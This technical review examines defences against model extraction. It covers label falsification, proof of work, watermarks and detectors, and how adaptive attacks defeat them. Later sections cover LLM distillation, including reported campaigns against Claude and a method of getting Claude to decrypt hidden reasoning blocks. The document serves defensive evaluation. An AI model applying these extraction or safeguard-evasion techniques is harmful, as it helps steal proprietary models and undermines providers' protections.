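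Tang and colleagues measured the damage by testing how well the highest probability separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score stayed at 0.8 or above when the altered probabilities could be up to a distance of 0.75 from the originals. At distances up to 1.5, it stayed above 0.7 in most cases, which they consider acceptable. An API that returns only labels always scores 0.5, so a customer who relies on confidence loses more from hard labels than from moderately distorted probabilities.

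Most of these defences add only a few milliseconds per query, which customers wouldn't notice. Prediction Poisoning is slower, and so is BDPL on inputs with many features.

### Medical uses and disclosure

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 skin photographs a year to an API that classifies each as melanoma or harmless. Of these, 200 show melanomas, and the model recognises 180. If the API flips a random 1% of its answers, it will on average mislabel about two of those 180 as harmless and nearly 100 harmless spots as melanomas. Some patients with harmless spots may then have an unnecessary biopsy.

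Selective relabelling can be worse for an individual clinic. A clinic whose scanner or patients differ from those in the training data may look like an attacker. AMAO would then return the least probable class for the images on which the model is most confident. With only two classes, melanoma and harmless, the melanomas the model identifies most confidently would be labelled harmless. High average accuracy can hardly justify such errors, and the model's owner should refuse suspicious queries instead.

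Customers can protect themselves only if they know about the relabelling. Otherwise, they might blame their camera for wrong labels, or use the API's answers to train staff or check another model. The owner should at least publish accuracy measured with the defence switched on. Kariyappa and Qureshi treat the choice of threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and security, with the owner setting the minimum accuracy customers must get. The owner could write that minimum into the contract.

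An API's owner can tell customers that some labels are deliberately wrong without helping attackers much. An attacker can estimate a uniform relabelling rate anyway, and knowing the rate doesn't reveal which labels are false. DAWN relies on a secret key, so it still works when customers know about the scheme. But some customers will leave once they learn that the API gives false answers on purpose, and the owner should take this into account.

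### The case for accepting the loss

False labels are easiest to accept where mistakes do little harm and the model already makes many. An app that sorts holiday photographs with 93% accuracy won't become noticeably worse at DAWN's relabelling rates, which are below half a percent. If copying would destroy the owner's income, customers might also prefer a slightly less accurate service to none.

Defences that try to spoil the copy offer a less favourable trade-off. The table shows how many points of accuracy honest users and the copy lost in experiments by Chen and colleagues in which a Knockoff Nets attacker trained on the top class alone.

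| Dataset | Adaptive Misinformation: honest users | Adaptive Misinformation: copy | QUEEN: honest users | QUEEN: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| CUB-200 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10, both defences hurt honest users at least as much as they hurt the attacker. They did better on CUB-200, but even there the attacker's copy lost at most five points of accuracy.

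The best result for relabelling comes from Tang and colleagues' test on CUB-200. Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on the top class from 49.1% to 27.3%, while accuracy for honest users fell by only one point. However, the API also returned probabilities, which an attacker who knew the defence could use to estimate the original predictions. A copy trained on these estimates reached 71.6%, compared with 71.3% when there was no defence. The owner would have to withhold the probabilities to benefit from relabelling.

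### Protection that leaves the answers intact

A rate limit slows an attacker without changing any label. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 50,000 queries takes 50 days from one account, while a customer who sends 200 a day is unaffected. Customers who need more can ask for a higher limit, and the owner can check who they are before granting it. The main weakness is Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker. With 50 of them, the same attack would take one day.

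Proof of work makes the client solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adapts HashCash, a scheme also used in bitcoin mining. The server sends a string, and the client tries different endings until the hash of the combined string begins with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the server can check the result with a single hash. Each extra zero bit doubles the work, so seven extra bits multiply it by 128.

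The server sets the difficulty by estimating how much each user has learned. It trains many "teacher" models on the owner's data and lets them vote on every query. A query costs little if the teachers agree and more if they don't. With two classes, the cost depends on

½ · erfc((n₁ − n₂) / 2σ)

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the loser, and σ is the amount of random noise added to the votes. The result is the probability that the noise changes the winner. With 250 teachers and σ = 40, it is about one in 40,000 for a vote of 240 to 10 and 43% for a vote of 130 to 120. The server adds up these costs for each user and makes the puzzles harder as the total grows.

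Dziedzic and colleagues tested four datasets and eight attacks, and attackers' costs rose up to seven times as fast as honest users'. They report that this made attacks take up to 100 times as much computation, but at most doubled it for honest users. However, they assumed that honest users send images like the training data. Customers with unusual or borderline images would probably get harder puzzles, though they would still receive the model's real answer.

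Computation may also be too cheap to deter an attacker. If an ordinary puzzle takes one second and the attacker's take 100 seconds each, a 10,000-query attack needs 278 hours on one processor. At five cents an hour, that costs about $14. Making the puzzles much harder would slow honest customers too, especially on phones. One second is already far longer than the delays from most defences that change labels. An attacker who has suitable images and needs only their labels can also avoid the hardest puzzles by sending queries that look honest.

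Refusal suits services where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one. In the example with a million queries, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would refuse 9,990 honest queries instead of answering them falsely. The clinic could pass the refused photographs to a doctor, and complaints would show the owner which customers the detector misjudges. But refusals also help an attacker learn what the detector allows. A compromise is to give suspicious users the correct label but withhold the probabilities, which makes extraction harder without giving any honest customer a false label.

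## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

Many published tests use an attacker who trains on altered answers as if they were genuine. A real attacker may have read about the defence and can run it on their own models. A useful test therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only the owner's secrets, such as keys, training data and the protected model's parameters. An owner can run the test in five steps:

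1. Fix the attacker's images and the number of queries.
2. Without any defence, train one copy on the API's full answers and another on its top labels alone.
3. Adjust every defence until honest users lose the same amount of accuracy.
4. Run each adaptive attack against each defence.
5. Report the accuracy and fidelity of the best copy, with the variation between repeated runs.

### Setting up a fair comparison

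The images an attacker sends as queries can greatly change the result, so the owner should test with images both like and unlike the model's training data. Xu and colleagues tested their watermark, Neural Honeytrace, both ways on a CIFAR-10 model. When the attacker queried the API with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the copy was 83.23% accurate and the watermark worked on 65.0% of test images. With the protected model's own training images, the copy was 89.37% accurate, but the watermark worked on only 29.2% of test images.

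The query budget should include repeated and altered queries. An attack that sends five versions of each of 10,000 pictures should be compared with a plain attack that sends 50,000 different pictures.

Most defences have a setting that, when raised, does more harm to both the copy and honest users. If the owner compares two defences at one setting each, the one that looks better may simply be the one that harms honest users more. It is safer to run each at several settings, plot the copy's accuracy against honest users' accuracy, and compare the copies where honest accuracy is the same. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) use such curves in *ADS-C* and propose, as a minimum standard, that the copy should lose more than one point of accuracy for every point honest users lose. A defence that fails this standard is no better than deploying a worse model.

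Training each copy several times helps show which differences are real. Ullah and Khojasteh trained every copy three times, and the accuracy of copies of the undefended CIFAR-10 model had a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

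Fidelity should be measured against the protected model's real predictions, not its falsified answers.

### Training on the top label alone

The simplest adaptive attack is to train on the top label alone, which gets around any defence that always keeps the top class.

ADS-C, by Ullah and Khojasteh, is a recent defence of this kind. For each query, the API uses a small model that stands in for the attacker's copy to estimate which changes to the probabilities it returns would harm the copy most. It makes these changes as large as it can without altering the top class, so honest users who read only the label are unaffected.

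In Ullah and Khojasteh's test, the attacker sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on the altered probabilities gave a copy with 51.80% accuracy, compared with 81.44% without the defence. Training on the top labels gave 81.55%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.95%, 47.34% and 47.01%. They argue that the defence removes the attacker's reason to use the probabilities, but the attacker had little reason to use them anyway, since the undefended copies were about equally accurate with or without them. The protected models gave the top label such a high probability that the full set of probabilities contained almost no extra information.

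Ullah and Khojasteh also tested a version that can change the top class for a randomly chosen 10% of inputs. At the strongest setting, this lowered accuracy for honest users by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of copies trained on the top labels fell by about 8.5 points on each dataset, to 73.1% and 38.5%. The false labels follow a pattern that the copy can learn, which probably makes them more harmful to it than random ones. Even so, on CIFAR-10 the copy lost only slightly more accuracy than honest users did, and the attacker used ordinary training rather than a method designed for wrong labels.

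Averaging the answers to altered versions of each image also helps an attacker when the API returns only labels. If four versions get "dog" and one gets "cat", the average works like a soft label. In tests by Tang and colleagues, this raised the copy's accuracy from 55.54% to 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.10% to 53.33% on CUB-200. The owner should test the defence against averaged labels as well as single ones.

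### Recovering the original answers

An attacker who wants the probabilities can try to undo the changes. D-DAE, an attack that Yanjiao Chen and colleagues published in 2023, learns to do this from examples:

1. The attacker trains many small shadow models, whose clean predictions they can see.
2. They apply known defences to these predictions, which gives pairs of clean and altered answers.
3. They train a classifier to recognise from altered answers which defence an API uses.
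4. They train a second network to turn altered answers back into clean ones.
5. They query the API, pass its answers through the second network and train the copy on the results.

The D-DAE attack uses shadow models to train a network that recovers the original predictions from the altered ones. If a defence always moves 30% of the top class's probability to another class, the network can learn to move it back. The attack works less well if the shadow models' predictions differ much from the protected model's, and recovery can make the copy worse. When Tang and colleagues used D-DAE against Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell from 82.84% to 77.30%.

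Tang and colleagues proposed a Bayesian attack that needs no recovery network. The attacker considers every original answer that the defence could have turned into the one received, and averages them according to how likely they are. If y is the original answer and ŷ the altered one, the attacker's estimate is

ỹ = E[y | ŷ]

which has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. To compute it, the attacker runs the defence on many possible answers and stores the results in a table. Suppose the API returns 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat, and the table contains three equally likely originals that the defence turns into almost exactly this answer, with dog at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The attacker trains on the average, 0.90 dog and 0.10 cat.

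A complete table would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues tested a partial version, which treats each answer separately and samples possible originals from the neighbourhood of the true one. A real attacker doesn't know the true answer, so these results may overstate what the attack could achieve in practice. They are still useful as a demanding test. (D-DAE+, another attack in their tests, uses the same table to train D-DAE's recovery network.)

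Original predictions are hardest to recover when a defence turns many different ones into the same answer, because the attacker can't tell which one it was. Tang and colleagues prove that the more uncertain the original remains, the larger the error of any recovery method must be. Their defence ModelGuard-S therefore reuses earlier predictions as answers. ModelGuard-W instead returns the probabilities that do the most damage to a copy trained on them directly. On Caltech-256, such a copy reached only 56.02% under ModelGuard-W, but the Bayesian attack raised this to 80.83%, close to the 83.00% reached without a defence. The best attack on ModelGuard-S reached 75.17%, about the same as the 75.81% reached by the best attack on an API that returned only labels.

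QUEEN's false answers are also partly reversible. When it falsifies an answer, it returns 2h − y, where y is the original answer and h is its estimate of the copy's prediction. An attacker who can estimate h can recover y by subtracting the returned answer from 2h. The recovery is inexact when the API has to adjust 2h − y to avoid negative probabilities.

### The comparison in QUEEN

Chen and colleagues, who designed QUEEN, tested it and seven other defences against these attacks. The attacker copied a CIFAR-10 model by sending it 50,000 TinyImageNet pictures, as in Knockoff Nets. The table gives the copy's accuracy under six of the defences, and the last column gives the accuracy of the API's answers to honest users. "Best attack" also covers attacks that have no column of their own.

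| Defence | Top label only | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayesian attack | Best attack | Honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.78% | 87.42% | 87.42% | 87.42% | 87.42% | 92.74% |
| Hard labels only | 83.78% | 85.24% | 84.55% | 84.57% | 85.24% | 92.74% |
| Rounded probabilities | 83.78% | 87.45% | 87.01% | 86.99% | 87.45% | 92.74% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 83.78% | 84.36% | 86.44% | 87.24% | 87.24% | 92.74% |
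| ModelGuard-W | 83.78% | 64.73% | 58.17% | 85.16% | 85.16% | 92.74% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 82.11% | 78.38% | 84.51% | 86.93% | 86.93% | 90.15% |
| QUEEN | 81.17% | 78.21% | 50.24% | 84.24% | 84.24% | 90.01% |

Only Adaptive Misinformation and QUEEN lowered the accuracy of the top-label attacker's copy, by 1.7 and 2.6 points respectively. Against Adaptive Misinformation, the Bayesian attack then brought the copy back up to 86.93%, half a point below the copy of the undefended model.

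QUEEN had the lowest figure for the best attack, but it reduced honest users' accuracy by 2.7 points. An API that returned only hard labels came within one point of QUEEN's figure without reducing their accuracy at all. The one-point difference could be chance, because the table doesn't show variation between runs.

QUEEN did better on the other datasets. On CUB-200, the best copy reached 70.19% accuracy under QUEEN and 76.51% under hard labels, and honest users lost 1.7 points. On Caltech-256, the best copy's accuracy was 3.6 points lower under QUEEN than under hard labels, and honest users lost 3.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy was 3.1 points lower, and honest users lost 1.9 points.

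These advantages may be overstated, because the test leaves out an obvious attack, in which the attacker discards the probabilities and then averages the labels. On all three datasets, the best attack on hard labels averaged the answers to altered versions of each image. Chen and colleagues tried averaging against QUEEN only with the falsified probabilities, and the copies did no better than guessing.

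In a second setting, the attacker started with 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures and altered them by Jacobian-based augmentation. The copy trained on top labels reached 63.51% with no defence, 55.77% under Adaptive Misinformation and 61.45% under QUEEN. The Bayesian attack reversed the order, giving 74.11% under Adaptive Misinformation and 65.33% under QUEEN, compared with 74.41% for training on undefended probabilities. (For one undefended attack on probabilities, the table has 63.51% instead of 74.41%. This is probably a misprint, since Tang and colleagues measured 75.50% in a similar test.)

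### What a small gap costs the attacker

Pal and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how many extra queries an attacker needs to recover lost accuracy. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, their copy gained 6.7 points of fidelity when the attacker went from 30,000 queries to 120,000, or about 3.4 points for each doubling. If accuracy grows at the same rate, an attacker needs about 1.7 times as many queries to recover the 2.6 points lost to QUEEN, and about 1.4 times as many to recover the 1.7 points lost to Adaptive Misinformation.

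A 50,000-query attack would therefore grow to roughly 86,000 or 70,000 queries. The extra queries would cost about $3.60 or $2 at $0.0001 each, and about $360 or $200 at $0.01 each. These estimates hold only if the attacker has more pictures and the API falsifies about the same share of the additional answers. QUEEN may falsify a larger share, because it becomes stricter as a user covers more of each class.

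An attacker needs fewer extra queries to recover the same loss of accuracy when the copy is still poor. Between 10,000 and 30,000 queries, Pal and colleagues' copy gained almost nine points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker could recover the 7.7 points lost to Adaptive Misinformation in the second setting with less than twice as many queries. However, an attacker with only 1,000 pictures may gain less per doubling, because the extra queries would be altered versions of the same pictures.

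An attacker who can't send more queries has to accept a worse copy. Under QUEEN, the copy trained on top labels would make 1,883 mistakes on 10,000 test images instead of 1,622. That might matter to a company selling the copy as a precise tool, but it would probably matter little to someone who wants adversarial examples, because the highest fidelity in any attack fell only from 88.24% to 86.54%.

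### Older watermarks tested again

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested four older watermarks against several of these attacks. One of them, DAWN, withstood the recovery attacks and top-label training, although averaging defeats it. On CIFAR-10, copies repeated 49.11% of DAWN's false labels after plain training, 46.78% after D-DAE, 49.78% after the Bayesian attack and 49.44% after top-label training. DAWN's false answers look normal, so neither recovery nor top-label training can identify them.

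Watermarks trained into the protected model gave less predictable results. Top-label training cut the success rate of EWE from 39.9% to 8.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 22% to zero on CIFAR-100. On CUB-200, top-label training raised the success rate of MEA-Defender from 69.4% to 97.6%, while averaging reduced it to 4.0%, so an owner who tested only top-label training would have concluded that MEA-Defender was nearly perfect.

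A weaker watermark also takes many more queries to the suspected copy to detect. In the statistical test Xu and colleagues use, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the watermark's success rate, so a tenfold drop in that rate means 100 times as many queries.

### Common faults in evaluations

A weak attacker makes any defence look good, and low accuracy in the copy made without a defence is often a sign of one. In Chen and colleagues' averaging attack on CIFAR-10, the undefended copy reached only 65.43% accuracy, compared with 87.86% in a very similar test by Tang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore little evidence of how well any of the defences resist averaging. The attacker in Ullah and Khojasteh's test also seems weak. With 50,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images, the undefended copy reached 81.44%, about six points less than Tang and colleagues' copy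 achieved with TinyImageNet pictures. Ullah and Khojasteh used a smaller network and trained it without data augmentation, which real attackers can easily add. They also didn't run D-DAE or the Bayesian attack, and they leave to future work whether an attacker could estimate and subtract their changes.

The defences used for comparison can be weak too. Chen and colleagues compared QUEEN with ModelGuard-W because, they said, ModelGuard-W usually does better than ModelGuard-S. That is true against simple attacks, but Tang and colleagues found that ModelGuard-S does better against the strongest ones. On CUB-200, for instance, the best copy reached 67.69% under ModelGuard-W and 55.56% under ModelGuard-S.

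Testing only one architecture can favour the defender. QUEEN and ADS-C both use stand-in models to predict how an answer will affect the copy. In the ADS-C tests, the stand-in always had the same architecture as the copy, and in QUEEN's CIFAR-10 tests, the stand-ins were smaller versions of the attacker's network. A real owner doesn't know which network the attacker will train, so the test should include copies that differ from the stand-ins. Xu and colleagues varied the architectures of the protected model and the copy, and their watermark's success rate stayed at 43.8% or higher.

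Defences that detect out-of-distribution queries do better when the attack images look unusual, so the test should also include an attacker who already has suitable images and needs only labels.

Evaluations also seldom include a model that the attacker trains without the API. In the D-ADD experiments, a model trained only on 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 70.48% accuracy. Labelling those images would cost about $200 at the annotation price Shafran and colleagues quote. An attacker who has the images would therefore give up on an API whose answers produced a copy with accuracy much below 70%, so the owner gains nothing against this attacker by lowering the copy's accuracy further, to 10%.

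## Applying these defences to language models

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, while a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker copies a language model much as they would copy a classifier, by training a smaller model on its answers. AI companies call this distillation, a word that also covers the legitimate practice of training a small model on the answers of one's own larger model.

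### No single label to change

A language model can answer one question correctly in thousands of ways, so its owner has no single label to swap for another. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) remark in *JUDGESTEALER* that free-form text leaves little room to alter an answer without lowering its quality. The exception is a model that customers use as a judge, to score a text or pick the better of two. A score is a hard label, so the owner could falsify it like a class, with the same harm to honest users.

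False text can also do more harm than a false class label. A customer may follow a wrong instruction about a medicine, or run faulty code before anyone checks it. An attacker can often catch such errors more easily, by using a program to test code, recalculate sums and discard the answers that fail, so the deliberate mistakes would mostly reach people who don't check.

Near-duplicates are also harder to define for text. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" and "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults?" share few words but need the same answer. Changing "adult" to "child" in the first question barely alters the text but changes the correct answer. An alteration that small almost never matters in a photograph, so the API can reuse a stored label, but reusing a stored text answer could be dangerous.

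An owner can compare prompts with a sentence encoder, which compares texts by meaning, much as a similarity encoder compares pictures. The sentence encoder can show that an account keeps sending variations of one prompt, but it can't reliably show that two prompts should get the same answer. Many attacks on language models produce a second kind of near-duplicate, the templated prompt, which puts the same long instruction around a different task each time.

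Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Like a classifier's probabilities, this text is useful for training a copy because it contains much more information than the final answer. The owner can withhold the reasoning, as with probabilities, or release it in a form that is less useful for training.

### Altering text so that a copy learns less

The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested three ways of doing the latter.

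Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the model picks each token. Normally the API draws token x with a probability p(x). With the defence, it draws x in proportion to

p(x)^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ(x))

where τ is a temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence and Δ(x) estimates how much worse a copy would become by training on x. To estimate this, the owner keeps a small stand-in for the copy, with weights θ. The owner computes g, the direction in which a change to those weights most increases the stand-in's errors on a set of problems. If q is the probability the stand-in gives to a token, then

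Δ(x) = [log q(x; θ + εg) − log q(x; θ)] / ε

for a small step ε. A token that becomes more probable when the weights move in the harmful direction will, when a copy trains on it, push the copy's weights the same way.

Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Δ values are −3, 5 and 0. At λ = 0.1 (the benchmark's setting) and τ = 1, the probabilities become 0.43, 0.48 and 0.10. The user still gets text the model might have produced, but it contains more of the model's second-ranked tokens, and a larger λ makes mistakes more likely. The API also has to run two versions of the stand-in for every token.

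DOGe, short for defensive output generation, does this work before deployment. The owner retrains only the protected model's last layer, which turns its activations into token probabilities. The training objective rewards correct answers and, with a small weight, text that stand-in copies imitate poorly. The user should get the same final answer, with stranger wording in the text before it, and the API runs no slower.

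In trace rewriting, a language model rewrites the finished answer before the user sees it. The owner prompts this model to keep the conclusion but make the text less useful for training. This roughly doubles the amount of text the owner has to generate, and the user has to trust the rewriter not to introduce errors.

Liu and colleagues protected Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained copies that started from a related model with 7 billion. Each attack used 1,000 queries. Three attacks were run against the altered answers:

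- SeqKD sends prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of which real chatbot users wrote, and trains directly on the answers.
- QEDKS starts from three questions and expands them into templated questions and follow-ups to earlier answers.
- SODA begins with the SeqKD copy, then trains it to prefer the protected model's answers to its own.

The table gives each copy's average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

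| Attack | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's average score by 3.5 points. No other change in the table is much larger than one point, and in two cases the copy improved. Most of these differences mean little, because each average is uncertain by about half a point given the limited number of test questions, and the benchmark doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

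Liu and colleagues think the effects differ because each attack uses the answers differently, but the training settings may explain as much of the difference. With 1,000 answers, SeqKD updates the copy's weights only about 31 times, while QEDKS makes about 125 updates, each at ten times the learning rate. The benchmark also scores fidelity, which is how closely a copy's text resembles the protected model's. Two unrelated texts score about zero. Without any defence, the SeqKD copy scored −0.019. It had barely begun to imitate the protected model, so a defence had little imitation to disrupt. The QEDKS copy scored 0.142 without a defence, and antidistillation sampling lowered this to −0.074.

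A related test with Llama models supports the same conclusion. SeqKD copies were 60.70% accurate after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000. Training on a hundred times as many genuine answers didn't improve the copy, which suggests that its accuracy mostly reflects what the small model could already do before the attack. The benchmark doesn't report the small model's original accuracy, which would have shown whether this is true.

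These results do not support the three defences and are weak evidence against them. They also cover only one side of the trade-off, because the benchmark measured how much performance the copies lost but not how good the altered answers were for users.

### True answers that waste the attacker's queries

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, June 2026) proposes Knowledge Trap, a defence that gives no false answers but leads an attacker towards facts that are true and useless for the task the copy should perform. For a medical model, these include obsolete theories such as humoral pathology, the belief that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease.

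The owner prepares a honeypot of 1,500 topics for each field. A language model proposes the topics, and the owner keeps only those that improve a test model by no more than 0.02 when it trains on them. Each topic has a stored answer that mentions three others. This exploits attackers who look for unfamiliar terms in each answer and ask about those next, because the answer about one honeypot topic gives them three more to ask about.

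To start this off, the API scores every query for suspicion:

s = 0.20 + 0.15·L + 0.15·K + min(0.35, 0.7·(t + 1)/B)

L is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, K measures the presence of words such as "define", "explain" and "which", t counts the queries in the session, and B is the attacker's assumed budget. When s exceeds 0.6, the API answers normally but adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic.

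Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the protected model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy. With 500 queries, the defence reduced average fidelity across five sets of medical, financial and legal questions from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one medical set, fidelity fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. Doubling the number of queries to 1,000 raised fidelity on that set to only 57.2% with the defence in place, still below the 62.3% the attacker reached with 500 queries and no defence. Few of the image defences achieved as much against an attacker who could send more queries.

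The effect depends on the attacker following the bait. Fidelity fell by 3.8 points when the attacker chose prompts at random, and hardly at all when the prompts were fixed in advance or resembled ordinary use. The score also resets with each session. An attacker who split 500 queries across 20 sessions lost 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4), which is indistinguishable from no effect. Liu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include Knowledge Trap, although the two papers share an author.

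None of the 8,242 honest questions that Dai and Dong passed through the detector triggered the defence, but these were exam and benchmark questions, probably without a long session behind them. Eight tokens is a short sentence, so an ordinary question containing "which" scores 0.50 if K is 1. With B = 500, the session term raises that score above 0.6 at about the 72nd query. In a separate check on heavy honest users, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, which leaves a small margin below 0.6 and doesn't show how high the remaining 5% scored.

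A flagged customer still receives the correct answer, which is a large advantage over relabelling. But the added sentence is more of a problem than the honeypot's facts, because the templates present the honeypot topic as resembling or illuminating the subject of the question, while the API picks the topic without regard to that subject. A doctor might read that a drug's mechanism has something in common with humoral pathology, which is false, even if obviously so.

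### Detectors and watermarks on text

Liu and colleagues also tested three detectors on queries converted to numbers by a sentence encoder. They adapted PRADA, which examines the distances between queries, and SEAT, which looks for queries that are too similar. The third, MMD, uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how much two collections differ, to compare a batch of queries with ordinary traffic. It can therefore detect an unusual mix even if no two queries are alike.

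Each detector classified batches of 50 queries. Liu and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 16 benign batches, then tested it on four other benign batches and on 20 batches from each attack.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

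MMD and SEAT caught every batch from QEDKS, whose questions all descend from three originals. They caught only one SeqKD batch in 20, which is about what thresholds set at the 95th percentile of honest traffic would flag by accident. Most SeqKD prompts were real people's questions, so they gave the detectors nothing unusual to find. Image detectors that look for near-duplicates fail against Knockoff Nets for the same reason.

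The false-positive rates in this test are close to meaningless. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still have a 1 in 16 chance of clearing four in a row.

Watermarks did no better. The benchmark tested three that make small, secret changes to the model's choice of words, which a copy should inherit. With one of them, Radioactivity, the test on a QEDKS copy gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, meaning that a signal that strong would almost never arise by chance. But a QEDKS copy trained on answers without the watermark gave 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The first result therefore didn't show that the copy had inherited the watermark, although it would have looked like overwhelming proof to an owner who tested only that copy. For SeqKD copies the p-value was 0.324, which is no evidence of a watermark.

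DuFFin, a fingerprinting method that does not alter the protected model's answers, compares how a suspect and the protected model answer 508 multiple-choice questions. Its ranking of three extracted copies against four other models scored 0.167, where guessing would score 0.5. The highest match score, 0.705, came from the official small version of the protected model, which is not a stolen copy. The three copies had match scores between 0.252 and 0.467.

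Liu and colleagues then had the attacker reword the answers before training on them. This weakened Radioactivity's signal, which had never been significant for SeqKD. But paraphrasing also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 56.05% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173, and translating the answers into French and back lowered accuracy to 48.62%. Rewording therefore harms the attacker's copy in a way that training on the top label of an image classifier does not.

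### Campaigns against Claude

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published the most detailed accounts of extraction in practice. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces hard labels that the model's owner could falsify.

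The average is only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the attackers' prompts with other customers' requests. According to Anthropic, repetition across accounts exposed the campaigns. A prompt asking for an expert data analysis looks harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing helped to connect the accounts, because the text of the prompts could not have connected them alone.

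The numbers grew during the year. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), an article about Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Every request included the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning.

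Moonshot's reported method poses a harder problem for detector designers. Infobae reports that the company secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers. Such requests differ from legitimate queries only in who receives the answer, so a detector that examines only their content has the same problem that MMD and SEAT have with SeqKD.

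### Restricting access to the reasoning

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens and that the safeguards had a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

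Much of the effort goes into keeping the reasoning secret. Claude's API returns it only in encrypted blocks, which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt a block and print its contents. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer chose that option.

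The check first applied to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw most of the abuse. It applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On several models, Claude will read a block only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder to carry harvested conversations to a new account after a ban.

Unlike a detector, this check doesn't depend on inferences about users' intentions. But it also affects honest developers, because many programs shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through. Developers of these programs must either switch to methods that leave earlier messages unchanged or drop the blocks. Anthropic warns that dropping the blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude generates.

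CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* lists further measures. A classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, accounts that persist get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake would presumably pay too. If only one request in a thousand is hostile, even a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block about as many legitimate requests as hostile ones.

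All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them without its traffic records. A company can count only the extraction it recognises, so extraction that became harder to detect would look like a decline. Some attackers may also have switched to other models. CNN Chile reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on one of Anthropic's newest models and turned to an older version of Claude and to another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its defences.

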